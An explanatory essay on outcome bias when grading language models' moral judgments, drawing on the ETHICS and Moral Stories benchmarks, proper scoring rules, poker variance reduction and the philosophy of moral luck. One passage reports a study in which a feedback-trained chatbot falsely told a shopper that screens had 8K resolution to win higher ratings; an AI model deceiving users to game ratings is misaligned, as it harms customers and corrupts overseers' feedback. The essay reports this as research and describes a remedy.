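# Grading AI Moral Judgments by How Things Turned Out: The Problem of Outcome Bias

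## What it means to grade a moral judgment by its result

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by its result when the result adds nothing relevant to what the decider could have known. It matters for AI because researchers now test language models, the systems behind chatbots, on moral questions, and whoever writes such a test must decide which answers count as correct. One option is to grade by outcome, so that a model earns a point if it said an act was wrong and the act ended badly. That point may reflect either good judgment or luck.

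### Two mayors and one forecast

Two mayors of equally exposed towns on the same river receive the same forecast, which gives a 30% chance of flooding overnight. One orders an evacuation, and the other leaves everyone at home. Neither town floods. By morning, the evacuated town has paid for buses and lost a day's wages, and its residents want an explanation, while the residents of the other town have slept well.

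Judging who decided better requires knowing the stakes. Suppose an evacuation causes 2 units of harm, counting everything from the expense of buses to occasional road accidents, and would prevent 50 units of harm if a flood came. With a 30% chance of flooding, staying carries an expected harm of 0.30 × 50 = 15, compared with a certain harm of 2 from leaving. Evacuation was therefore the better choice, and would have been on any forecast above 2/50, or 4%.

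American negligence law makes the same comparison. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) sets out Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, under which a party may be liable for skipping a precaution if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of injury multiplied by the loss. The UK government's *Applying probabilistic flood forecasting in FIM* describes three versions for flood incident management (FIM), ranging from a rough probability threshold of, say, 20, 40 or 60 per cent to a calculation that weighs the average impact of the forecast water levels against the cost of acting.

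The number 30 doesn't settle the choice by itself. If evacuation had meant a loss of 20 units instead of 2, staying put would have been right. But both mayors knew the odds and the stakes before the night began, and what the river did afterwards changed neither. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet". The mayors' decisions should be judged as bets are, by the stakes and the odds.

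A decision can be good or bad, and so can its result, which gives four combinations. A result counts as bad here if the other choice would have turned out better.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** (evacuate) | The flood hits an empty town. A result-based grade says "right", correctly. | No flood comes and the town has paid for nothing. A result-based grade says "wrong", mistakenly. |
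| **Bad decision** (stay) | No flood comes and nobody has paid anything. A result-based grade says "right", mistakenly. | The flood catches people at home. A result-based grade says "wrong", correctly. |

Both mayors in the story land in the cells where the grade is mistaken. That is no freak of the example: if the forecast is sound, the river stays low on seven such nights in ten, and on each of those nights a result-based grade condemns the mayor who chose well and praises the one who gambled. (Had staying been the better choice, the same grade would have been correct seven nights in ten, and for no better reason.)

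In *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column in the American Statistical Association's magazine Amstat News, the statistician Mark Otto labels the four cells. A good decision with a bad result is a "bad beat", and a bad decision with a good result is "dumb luck". Poker players call the habit of confusing the two "resulting". After dumb luck, the second mayor will probably stay put next time too. Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because people reward the decision before anyone notices that the process behind it was flawed.

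A language model might be asked whether the second mayor did wrong by leaving the residents where they were. Given the stakes described, "yes" is a good judgment. But a test that grades verdicts by how events turned out would mark "yes" wrong and "no" right, so the model's score would depend on the mayor's luck.

### Judging before and after

Judging a decision *ex ante* means judging it on what the decider could know before the result, while judging it *ex post* means taking the result into account. Decision quality is an ex ante measure of how good a choice was given the information, options and stakes at the time. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* describes it in terms of how people make a decision rather than what follows, and adds that consistently better decisions lead, on average, to better outcomes. Everyone in this debate therefore accepts that results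 are relevant to why good decisions matter, but they disagree about what we can infer from a result about the decision that preceded it.

A grader who knows how things turned out can think the outcome was more predictable than it was, an error called hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski tested for it with a case similar to the mayors', in which a city had to decide whether to pay a drawbridge operator through the winter as a precaution against flooding. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24% of participants who did not know the outcome said the city should hire the operator, while 56.9% of those who knew that a flood had followed said it should have. Participants who knew about the flood also gave higher estimates of how probable it had been.

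A grader can show outcome bias without misjudging the odds. They can believe the chance was 30% and still mark the first mayor down because no water came. Baron and Hershey isolated this effect by telling their subjects the probabilities, so the outcome gave them no good reason to revise those probabilities. Any difference between the ratings of lucky and unlucky decisions then had to come from the outcome itself.

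They made an exception for cases where the decider knew things that the grader does not, which they call Actor Information. The result is then a fair clue to what the decider knew. If all one knows of a space shuttle launch is that it ended in disaster, it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision. The result becomes less useful as a clue as the grader learns what the decider knew. A grader who has the mayors' forecast and their costs can't learn anything more about their decisions from the weather.

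### What an AI ethics test consists of

*Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) defines a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric. It helps to split a moral benchmark into four parts: a case, the model's verdict on it, an answer key listing the verdicts that count as correct, and a score, usually the share of verdicts that match the key.

The ETHICS dataset shows how a model's moral judgments can be graded. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, with more than 130,000 examples. In the section on commonsense morality, a narrator describes doing something, and the model must predict whether, by ordinary moral standards, the narrator clearly should not have done it. Crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, wrote the short cases, and the long ones came from curated Reddit posts.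 To keep out ambiguous examples, the researchers had several workers relabel each one and discarded those with low agreement. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have had a good reason. More recently, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) used the dataset to test reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training.

Hendrycks and colleagues assume that the text of a case contains all the information that matters for the answer. If so, Baron and Hershey's exception does not apply, because there is no private knowledge that the ending could reveal.

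The key is where luck gets in or stays out, and its contents can come from three places.

A *consequence key* counts a verdict as correct if the act it recommended had, or would have had, good results. Under this key, the second mayor's decision counts as correct.

A *consensus key* takes its answers from what people later came to believe. Suppose that fifty years later everyone in the valley thinks it disgraceful to leave residents in the path of a possible flood. The verdict "wrong" is then marked correct, whether or not the river flooded that night. *ProgressGym* (2024), which aims to align AI with a millennium of moral progress, takes this kind of approach. The standing worry, which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), is that people who hold today's views will naturally find them closer to the truth than yesterday's.

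A *panel key* records the judgments of people who considered the case on the facts available at the time. To make one, a researcher could give a dozen people the forecast and the costs, without telling them what the river did, and record their answers. The ETHICS labels are roughly a panel key, with crowdworkers as the panel. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object to grading verdicts alone and score several parts of a model's reasoning. They use ethicists as the baseline, according to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026).

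Of the three, only the panel key is meant to measure decision quality directly, but a panel can be wrong for reasons unrelated to luck. For *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled random samples of 100 prompts from each of three sections of ETHICS. In the utilitarianism section, they disagreed with the crowdworkers on 19% of the pairs and found that 17% of the prompts needed more context to be answered properly. Missing context also matters for luck, because a panel that has to guess what the decider knew has a reason to use the ending as a clue, if the case includes one.

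### The objection that no moral benchmark is possible

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible, whatever answer key it uses, because a benchmark needs a ground truth, a fact against which to check the model's answer. Just as an image recognition benchmark relies on facts about what a photograph shows, an ethics benchmark would need facts about what is right, and we would have to be able to discover them. Moral realists believe that such facts exist, but emotivists think moral claims express attitudes and so cannot be true or false, and error theorists think all moral claims are false. A researcher who publishes a score for how ethical a model is therefore sides with the realists, usually without realizing it.

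On this account, researchers only have data about opinion. The main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game that asked the public whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In an earlier summary of the argument in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) calls such answers sociological facts, which are a poor substitute for moral facts. If most people say they want a car to swerve, that does not show that it should. The dilemmas are also a strange choice for a test, since philosophers designed them to have no agreed answer.

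Another argument, which does not depend on metaethics, is that no fixed dataset covers all the rare cases that arise in real situations, and in moral matters the rare case may be the one in which someone dies. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that researchers should talk about values instead of "ethics", which requires them to say whose values they mean.

The argument is strong against calling the score a measure of ethics. A model that matches crowdworkers on 90% of cases can predict crowdworkers' judgments, and a company that advertises it as 90% ethical is misleading its customers. It is less clear that the argument rules out the tests themselves, since a test can still measure something relative to a stated set of values and contexts. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin draw the milder conclusion that ethical benchmarks make sense only in those terms.

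Even someone who rejects this objection and believes there is a fact about whether the second mayor did wrong still faces the problem of luck, because they don't yet know which answer key records that fact. If the fact depends on what the mayor could have known, a consequence key measures the weather rather than the mayor's conduct. If the outcome can by itself make the mayor more or less blameworthy, a possibility philosophers debate under the name of resultant moral luck, a consequence key might be tracking something real, but that would need a separate argument. The same problem arises when the standard is a set of values rather than ethics. A town council that declares it values protecting residents at reasonable cost must still say whether the second mayor lived up to that value or was just lucky.

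### Where results enter a test

People already grade ethics by results in some cases and propose doing so in others. The proposal is tempting because results are public, using them avoids disputes among ethicists, and they are harder to change with flattery than a human rater's opinion.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make the best case for them. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback: evaluators rate answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers that rate well. The trouble is that evaluators usually rate on the spot, so they are rating their own expectations, and the chatbot has just shaped those. In a simulated shop, a model trained this way told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the options had one. Neither did. Over the course of training, customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases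 fell until it was negative. The remedy was to simulate the purchase and what came of it, show that to the evaluator, and only then ask for a rating. Real value then rose, and the model admitted that none of the screens was 8K. (The evaluator in training was another language model, though a separate study with human users also favoured the method.)

This is good evidence that seeing results can improve a rating, and the design also explains why. The chatbot could see the full table of product features and the customer could not, so the result revealed something the chatbot already knew. Baron and Hershey call this Actor Information. The mayors were hiding nothing, so a grader who watched the river would learn about the river rather than about anything the mayors knew. The method also samples outcomes repeatedly and aims at their average, while the mayors had one night each. How much one outcome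 can show is a separate statistical question.

Results can also affect a moral test even when nobody has proposed grading by them. For *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to write 12,000 short narratives, each with an action that follows a social norm, an action that breaks it, and a likely consequence of each. The correct label for an action depends only on the norm. But the writers, without being told to, tended to give moral actions happy consequences and immoral actions unhappy ones. A classifier that saw only the action told moral from immoral with 79 to 84% accuracy, depending on how the researchers split the data. When the consequence was the only context added, accuracy rose to 98 to 99%, which the researchers attributed to the classifier detecting the mood of the ending.

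The writers had mostly filled two cells of the mayors' table, good decisions that end well and bad ones that end badly. Emelin and colleagues remark that this is arguably true to life for the most part, and they may be right. But a test with so few good decisions that end badly, or bad ones that end well, can hardly distinguish a model that judges actions from one that judges outcomes. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* uses the same stories in this form, pairing each action with its consequence and counting the norm-following path as the right choice.

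The choice of cases can also introduce outcome bias, before anyone labels them. Baron and Hershey observe that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. A test writer who collects real cases from inquiries, lawsuits and newspapers will therefore find many mayors who stayed put and were flooded, but very few who stayed put and were spared. Even if every label is fair, a model could learn from such a collection that reckless decisions are the ones that end in disaster.

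Raters can also introduce outcome bias. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports a survey of more than 2,000 people that included one of Baron and Hershey's questions, about a physician who goes ahead with a heart operation. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents rated the decision 1.66 on average when the patient lived and 0.88 when the patient died, even though the successful operation had the higher risk of death (8% against 2%). If people like these label the cases for a panel key and are told how each case ended, their labels will have the same bias.

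## How much one outcome can show about a decision

A grader who knows only how a case ended still has some evidence about the decision, because sound decisions usually end well more often than unsound ones. If we know how often each kind of decision succeeds, we can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how strong that evidence is.

Suppose that sound decisions succeed 80% of the time and unsound ones 60%, and that the grader initially thinks a decision is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Out of 100 such decisions, 50 are sound, and 40 of those succeed. Of the 50 unsound ones, 30 succeed. So 40 of the 70 successes come from sound decisions, and a success raises the grader's confidence that the decision was sound only from 50% to 57%. A failure has a larger effect, lowering that confidence from 50% to 33%, since 10 of the 30 failures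 come from sound decisions.

If a test writer turned these 100 decisions into a consequence key by marking each success "right" and each failure "wrong", 40 of the labels would be mistaken: the 10 sound decisions that failed and the 30 unsound ones that succeeded. A model that could tell sound decisions from unsound ones perfectly would score 60% on this test, while one that approved every decision would score 70%.

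*Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, proposes the same reasoning as a rule for courts. An outcome counts as evidence to the extent that it was more likely under one side's account of the facts than under the other's. In the example, success is about 1.3 times (80/60) as likely after a sound decision as after an unsound one, so it is weak evidence that the decision was sound. If both kinds of decision succeeded equally often, the outcome would provide no evidence either way.

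A good outcome can even be evidence that the decision was the worse one. The mayor who stays put gets the better result on seven nights in ten, so a grader who knew only that a mayor's choice had worked out should guess that the mayor stayed, which was the worse decision. Adding up harm instead of counting successes corrects this, but only over many nights.

### How many cases it takes

If sound deciders succeed 80% of the time and unsound ones 60%, an evaluator who starts out 50% confident that a decider is sound needs to see eleven successes in a row to become more than 95% confident. A sound decider has less than a 9% chance of succeeding all eleven times.

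A fairer design compares two deciders over a long series. The usual standard asks for a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Under that standard, the number of decisions needed from each decider is roughly

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two success rates. For 80% and 60% this comes to about 80 decisions each. For 75% and 70% it comes to about 1,250 each, because the gap is a quarter as wide and the formula divides by its square. Two competent deciders, or two decent AI models, may well be closer together than that.

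The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, and historical examples often aren't. If there are twenty towns on the mayors' river, one dry night makes every mayor who stayed put look right, so a grader who counts twenty successes has only one independent outcome. The same problem arises when a test writer draws several moral questions from one financial crash, such as whether the bank was wrong to lend, the regulator wrong to wait, and the adviser wrong to recommend shares. The crash settles all of these questions at once, and most of the answers would have been different without it.

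Statisticians have a standard correction for correlated outcomes. If a test has n verdicts in groups of m, and the outcomes within a group have correlation r, the test is equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent verdicts. Suppose a test has 200 verdicts drawn from ten wars and crashes, twenty from each. If the outcomes within each event are perfectly correlated, the 200 verdicts are equivalent to 10 independent ones. At a correlation of one half, they are equivalent to about 19. Both figures are far below 80, and a test writer can't create more wars or crashes to raise them.

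### When a result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey allow outcomes two proper uses. One is as a clue to Actor Information, and they think this use matters most when deciders have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. They add that the outcome may be a clue to what the decider believed, but not to what the decider valued.

*Hindsight Evidence* opens with a case that turns on this. In *Sherrod v. Berry*, a police officer shot and killed a driver who had reached into his coat, and a search then found no weapon. Most of the judges on the appeals court held that the jury should not learn this, because the officer had not known it when he fired. The dissenters replied that it could help the jury decide what sort of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer's description of it. By the test of likelihoods the dissenters have a point, since a man with no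 gun is less likely to move as if drawing one, and witnesses disagreed about the movement. If the jury had a clear film of everything the officer saw, the empty coat would add much less. (Whether jurors can give such a fact its proper weight and no more is another matter.)

The other proper use of an outcome is to learn about the odds for next time. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck of unknown make-up. You learn something about the share of red cards from each draw, unless you already know that the deck is ordinary and you put each card back. Learning this way takes a run of similar decisions. A grader who distrusted the mayors' forecaster could reasonably check whether the river floods on about 30% of the nights for which the forecaster gave a 30% chance, but would learn little from one night.

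Hershey and Baron returned to the subject in *Judgment by outcomes: When is it justified?* (1992). According to Lipshitz's reply, *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995), they complained that research had failed to establish that judging decisions by their outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz objects that their criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing that because rain makes the street wet and the street is wet, it has rained.

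The objection holds against anyone who concludes from a failure that the decision was probably bad. If 90% of decisions were sound, with the same success rates as before, a failed decision would still have an 82% chance of being sound. But by Bayes' rule, a failure does make it more likely that the decision was bad, provided that bad decisions fail more often than sound ones. So judging by outcomes is a mistake only when the grader gives the outcome more weight than the likelihoods support.

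### The road not taken

To call a result good or bad, a grader has to compare it with what the other choice would have led to. This is unusually easy in the mayors' case, because their orders don't affect the river, and anyone who sees it in the morning can tell how both choices would have turned out. A surgeon whose patient dies during an operation can't observe how long the patient would have lived without it.

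Computer scientists call one form of this difficulty the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which results can be observed. Jon Kleinberg and others have studied it in bail hearings, where a judge finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only by releasing the defendant.

Suppose two judges are each randomly assigned 100 defendants. The strict judge releases 40, of whom 2 abscond. The lenient judge releases 80, made up of the same kinds of people plus 40 more, and 8 abscond. The strict judge has a lower failure rate, 5% against 10%, but the extra 40 people account for about 6 of the lenient judge's 8 absconders. The strict judge has therefore jailed about 34 people who would have come back in order to hold about 6 who would not. Whether that is a fair trade is a moral question, but nobody could see the trade from the strict judge's record alone, because it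 shows outcomes only for the people released.

The lenient judge's releases can stand in for the missing outcomes here because the two judges saw comparable defendants. Nobody has a comparable set of countries, half of which entered a given war. The writer of a consequence key must therefore supply the result of the option not taken, and the key then records the writer's own judgment about the case.

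### Scoring probabilities instead of verdicts

Outcomes are a much better standard when the answer is a probability. The most common way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of flooding scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the river stays low and 0.7² = 0.49 if it floods.

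Consider a forecaster who believes that the chance is 30% and wonders what to report.

| Reported chance | Score if no flood | Score if flood | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| **30%** | 0.09 | 0.49 | **0.21** |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The honest report always has the best expected score. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A scoring method with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The squaring matters because with the plain difference between forecast and result, the forecaster's best report would be 0%, and the rule would reward false certainty.

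Luck still affects scores under a proper rule. Someone who always reports 0% on such nights beats the honest forecaster on seven in ten of them. It would take about 75 independent nights to show, by the standard used above, that the honest forecaster is better.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, collects enough questions to make this work. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. For each question Metaculus takes the probability each team gave to what actually happened, and scores the bots at 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio, another proper rule. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, which corresponds to giving the true result about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and the difference was statistically significant. By spring 2026 they were at −1.25,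 and in the summer at −0.26. The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. (The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar catching-up on another test, against people with outstanding forecasting records.)

Outcome grading worked here. It detected a large difference between the teams when there was one, and when their results became equal, there were no grounds for naming a winner. The forecasters answer many questions on unrelated subjects, and their forecasts don't affect whether the events happen, so there is usually no untried alternative whose outcome remains unknown. They also know beforehand what will count as a yes.

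Observing what happened can settle a forecast but not a moral verdict. A model might assign a 95% probability to the second mayor having done wrong. To compute a Brier score for that judgment, someone has to enter a 1 if the mayor did wrong or a 0 if not, but observing the river establishes only whether there was a flood.

Using the flood as a stand-in for whether evacuation was right makes matters worse. Suppose the test counts "evacuating was right" as true only if the river flooded. A model that assigns a 100% probability to evacuation being right and 30% to a flood has an expected score of 0.70 if it reports 100%, but can improve that to 0.21 by reporting 30%. The rule is still proper, but it now rewards an honest estimate of whether the river will flood. Training on it would teach a model to answer moral questions by estimating how things will turn out.

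One can score only the factual part of a moral judgment this way. If a model condemns the second mayor because it thinks a flood was likely, one can compare its estimate with how often the river floods over many nights. That comparison can't show how much a lost day's wages matters beside a drowned family.

### Subtracting the luck

Poker researchers have a way to learn more from each result. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) starts from a match in which the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a compulsory opening bet), which professionals consider a huge margin. Even so, the result was only on the edge of statistical significance, because the luck of the cards obscured the difference in skill.

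Their remedy is to correct the result of each hand for luck. Suppose the last card has a 20% chance of winning a player 90 chips and an 80% chance of losing them 10. Before the card falls, the player's position is worth 10 chips on average. The researchers subtract the position's value after the card from its value before, and add the difference to the player's result. If the good card comes, the correction is 10 − 90 = −80, and the win of 90 becomes 10. If a bad card comes, the correction is 10 − (−10) = 20, and the loss of 10 also becomes 10, so the player is credited with the value of the position whichever card falls.

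Real values are hard to estimate, but the method works even with bad estimates. If the researchers wrongly thought the good card was worth only 60 chips, they would value the position at 4, and the corrected results would be 34 with the good card and 4 with a bad one. These still average 10 over many hands. The corrections cancel out in the long run as long as the probabilities of the cards are right. Better estimates reduce the scatter but don't change the long-run average.

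AIVAT corrects for luck in the program's own moves as well as in the cards. Good poker players vary their moves at random, so a program can be lucky in which move it happens to make. When the researchers know the program's strategy, they can correct for this luck the same way they do for the cards. They also average over the other private cards the program might have held, since an opponent who couldn't see them would have played the same way. In no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of a single hand from about 26 chips to about 8, so a match needs roughly a tenth as many hands. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists the evaluations of the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus among the landmark uses of these techniques.

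The forecast lets us apply the same correction to the mayors. The second mayor stayed put and the river stayed low, so the harm was 0. The expected harm had been 15, so the correction adds 15, giving a corrected harm of 15. If the river had flooded, the harm would have been 50 and the correction −35, again giving 15. The first mayor's corrected harm is 2 in either case. One night is now enough to rank the two decisions correctly, but only because the correction removes the effect of whether the river flooded. It leaves the expected harms, which anyone could have calculated the evening before.

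In poker, the subtraction leaves how well the player did against opponents whose strategy nobody knows. That is worth measuring, and researchers can measure it because everyone knows what is in a deck of cards. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the odds when a government decides whether to intervene in a civil war. A grader could guess them, but wrong odds, unlike wrong values, can bias the corrections, and more cases would not remove the error.

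### Leaving the outcome out

If an outcome adds nothing once the grader knows the odds and the stakes, the grader might as well not collect it. Helzner (2026) takes this approach in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* and objects to both of the usual kinds of answer key. A key of correct choices is often impractical, because experts are expensive and disagree. A key of outcomes "measures the wrong thing", because a result depends on how the uncertainty resolves, which the decider does not control. Treating outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality would require strong assumptions, such as that the decider has suitable incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

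Helzner instead uses a single number, α, to measure how closely a decider's choices follow expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible results, weighted by how likely the decider thinks they are. The odds of choosing one option over another are e^(αd), where d is the first option's expected utility minus the second's. At α = 0 the decider picks at random, and as α grows the decider more reliably picks the option with the higher expected utility.

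If a flood that catches everyone at home is worth 0 and a dry night at home is worth 1, then evacuating on a 30% forecast of flooding is worth 0.96 and staying is worth 0.70. A mayor with an α of 5 would evacuate on about 79% of such nights, and a mayor with an α of 20 would evacuate on more than 99%. Both percentages are the same whether or not the river later floods.

To test the method, Helzner had two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, choose which insurance claims to send for investigation and which of several gambles on urns to take. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five settings of its temperature, which controls how random its output is. On the urns, GPT-4o's α fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to about 52 at the highest, and it fell on the insurance claims too. A measure of how reliably a model picks the better option should behave roughly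 this way. Claude showed no clear trend. But on the insurance claims, the study could reliably detect only a slope steeper than the one it found for GPT-4o, so this shows little about whether the models differ.

Helzner cautions that a low α may come from randomness or from a decider who consistently follows some other rule, and that the choices alone don't show which. Values of α also depend on the set of problems and on the statistical model, so they can be compared within one design but can't establish which of two AI systems is more rational in general.

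The method has a more serious limit when used to grade moral judgment. It estimates α fairly well but can barely separate a decision-maker's beliefs from its values. A mayor who decides against evacuating because a flood seems unlikely and one who does so because drowned residents don't matter much to him can make the same choices and get the same α, although most people would judge them very differently. Even if the method could tell them apart, it would not give the callous mayor a lower score. A mayor who considers the cost of buses and lost wages but not the harm to residents will consistently decide against evacuating, whatever the forecast, and will get the highest possible α.

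## Whether results belong in a moral verdict

Outcome bias is a mistake only if the result is irrelevant to what the grader is judging. The result is irrelevant to decision quality by definition. Wrongness and blame are harder cases, because some philosophers think a person can deserve more blame just because things went badly. If they are right, a rater who condemns the second mayor more harshly after a flood may not be making a mistake.

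### Two drivers and a painter

Most people find something like the control principle plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines it, roughly, as the view that we can morally assess people for something only to the extent that it depends on factors they control. It follows that if two people differ only in ways neither could control, we should assess them alike.

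Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, collected cases in which we judge people partly by results they didn't control. A truck driver has neglected to get his brakes checked. Usually nothing comes of it, and he has only a little carelessness to blame himself for. If a child runs into the road and the truck can't stop in time, he will blame himself for a death, although he was no more careless and had no control over the child. A drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement is lucky in the same way if nobody is walking there. The law also punishes attempted murder less than murder, even if the victim survived only because a bird flew into the bullet's path. Each case is an outcome-swapped pair, meaning two versions that are identical except for how they end.

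Nagel argues that we can state this difference in advance, so it can't be due to the shock of seeing a dead child. A parent who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while racing up the stairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it hasn't. Hindsight bias can't explain that judgment either, because the parent makes it before knowing the result.

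Nagel separates four kinds of luck. Resultant luck, the kind that grading by results brings in, is luck in how an act turns out. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. A careless mayor of a hilltop town, for example, may never have to make a decision that exposes the carelessness. Constitutive luck is luck in one's temperament and abilities, and causal luck is luck in the earlier events that led one to act as one did. The control principle seems to rule out blame that depends on any of these, and Nagel finds nothing left to judge once all four are removed. He doesn't think we can simply drop the principle, and he offers no solution.

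Nagel was replying to an essay by Bernard Williams, also called *Moral Luck*, which Information Philosopher reproduces in revised form. Williams imagines a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who takes other people's claims on him seriously but abandons them to paint, without being able to know whether he has the talent. Williams argues that only success can justify the choice, and that no moral rule could have justified it beforehand. He thinks a rule excusing anyone "reasonably convinced" of being a great artist would be absurd, because it's unclear what would make that conviction reasonable. The kind of failure also matters. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stopped him from painting, he would never learn whether he had been wrong, but if he turned out to be a bad painter, he would know that he had been.

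Williams's account of Gauguin gives less support than it first appears to for the mayor who stayed put and was lucky, because it describes how the painter can see his own life. Williams allows that even a successful Gauguin may have no way to justify himself to the people he hurt. (Nagel objects that such feelings need not be moral.) Results can matter in this way only when someone has staked the meaning of a life on the choice. In recurring decisions, Williams thinks people identify more with how well they deliberated than with how one case turned out. He also says that a trustee has no right to gamble with children's money, even if any profits will go to the children, and that winning does not remove the objection. A mayor who bets the residents' lives on a dry night is much closer to the trustee than to the painter.

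Nagel gives results a larger role in politics. In his view, the Decembrists, who led Russian troops into a failed revolt against the tsar in 1825, would be heroes if they had won. Because they lost, they bear some responsibility for the terrible punishments their soldiers suffered. Nagel agrees that we can also assess such a choice by what the rebels could have known, but denies that this assessment is enough. Still, he holds that some acts are too bad or too risky for any result to make them right.

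### Denying that results change blame

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman keeps the control principle by separating the scope of responsibility (how many things a person is responsible for) from its degree (how responsible the person is). Khoury, in *Moral Luck*, quotes him as saying that "degree of responsibility counts for everything, scope for nothing". *A Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck* gives the example of two people who shoot at a target although they know that two girls are playing nearby. One of the girls comes out of the bushes, and one shooter's bullet kills her. Only that shooter is to blame for a death, so the scope of their blame differs, but the degree is the same because both took the same risk.

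Zimmerman applies the same reasoning to circumstances. George kills a man who insulted him. Georg would have done the same, but he is deaf and never hears the insult. According to Zimmerman, Georg is just as blameworthy as George, although there is no killing for him to be blameworthy for. Khoury points out that for nearly any act, there are circumstances in which we would freely have done it, so this reasoning implies that we are all about as blameworthy, and as praiseworthy, as it is possible to be. That conclusion is hard to accept. We can avoid it by applying the distinction to results alone, as many philosophers do, but then we must explain why luck in circumstances should affect how blameworthy someone is when luck in results does not.

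Norvin Richards argues instead that results only give us evidence about the person who acted. We seldom know how reckless a driver was or how determined an assassin was, and what happened is some evidence of it. This is Baron and Hershey's point about Actor Information, applied to blame. The result changes what an observer is entitled to conclude about the driver, but not what the driver deserves.

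We can test this by describing the facts so fully that the result adds no information. If Richards is right, the difference in blame should then disappear. It does for many people. Kneer and Machery report in *No luck for moral luck* that the vast majority judge a lucky and an unlucky agent alike when they see both cases together.

Richards also makes a stronger claim, that people deserve blame only for their character, and critics have mostly attacked that claim. In *Against the Character Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*, Hartman (2019) imagines that a malicious neurosurgeon kidnaps Jim, a saint, and gives him every moral vice. Jim is now a bad person, but it would be odd to blame him for it. This objection works well against Nicholas Rescher and Judith Jarvis Thomson, who hold that it doesn't matter how someone came by their character, but not against Richards, who counts only the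 traits a person acquired voluntarily. Either way, one can accept that results are evidence about the agent without accepting that people deserve blame only for their character.

Two more recent arguments also favour denying that results belong in a moral verdict. Matt Talbert (2024) considers two assassins who both shoot the same victim. In one version either bullet would have been enough to kill, and in another both were needed. Philosophers disagree about which version gives each assassin the larger causal share in the death, and the answer depends on one's theory of causation. But nobody needs a theory of causation to decide how blameworthy the assassins are. Talbert infers that their causal share in the death does not affect how blameworthy they are, and therefore that the death itself does not affect it either.

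David Enoch (2019) starts with the example of a basketball coach choosing who takes the last shot of a tied game. We judge the coach's rationality by the odds, whether or not the ball goes in, and Enoch sees no reason why moral assessment couldn't work the same way. He adds that we assess people partly to predict what they will do next, and that the quality of their decisions predicts this better than the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people do use past results to make predictions. They do, but a single result is usually poor evidence, as the arithmetic of sound and unsound decisions showed, so the objection seems to describe outcome bias without justifying it.

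### Accepting that they do

We resent a driver who kills someone more than one who doesn't, and we feel guiltier when we have caused harm ourselves. Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, thinks the best explanation for these feelings is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. He also denies that we were ever committed to the control principle. He thinks we object instead to blame that depends on freak events. If a gunman hits his target on a still day, nobody would call it luck, even though he had no control over the wind.

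But outcome bias would also make people feel that blame depends on results. Survey respondents rated a physician's decision to operate lower when the patient died, though hardly anyone would defend counting the result when rating a decision. If outcomes influence people that strongly even where they shouldn't, the feeling that blame varies with results is weak evidence that it does.

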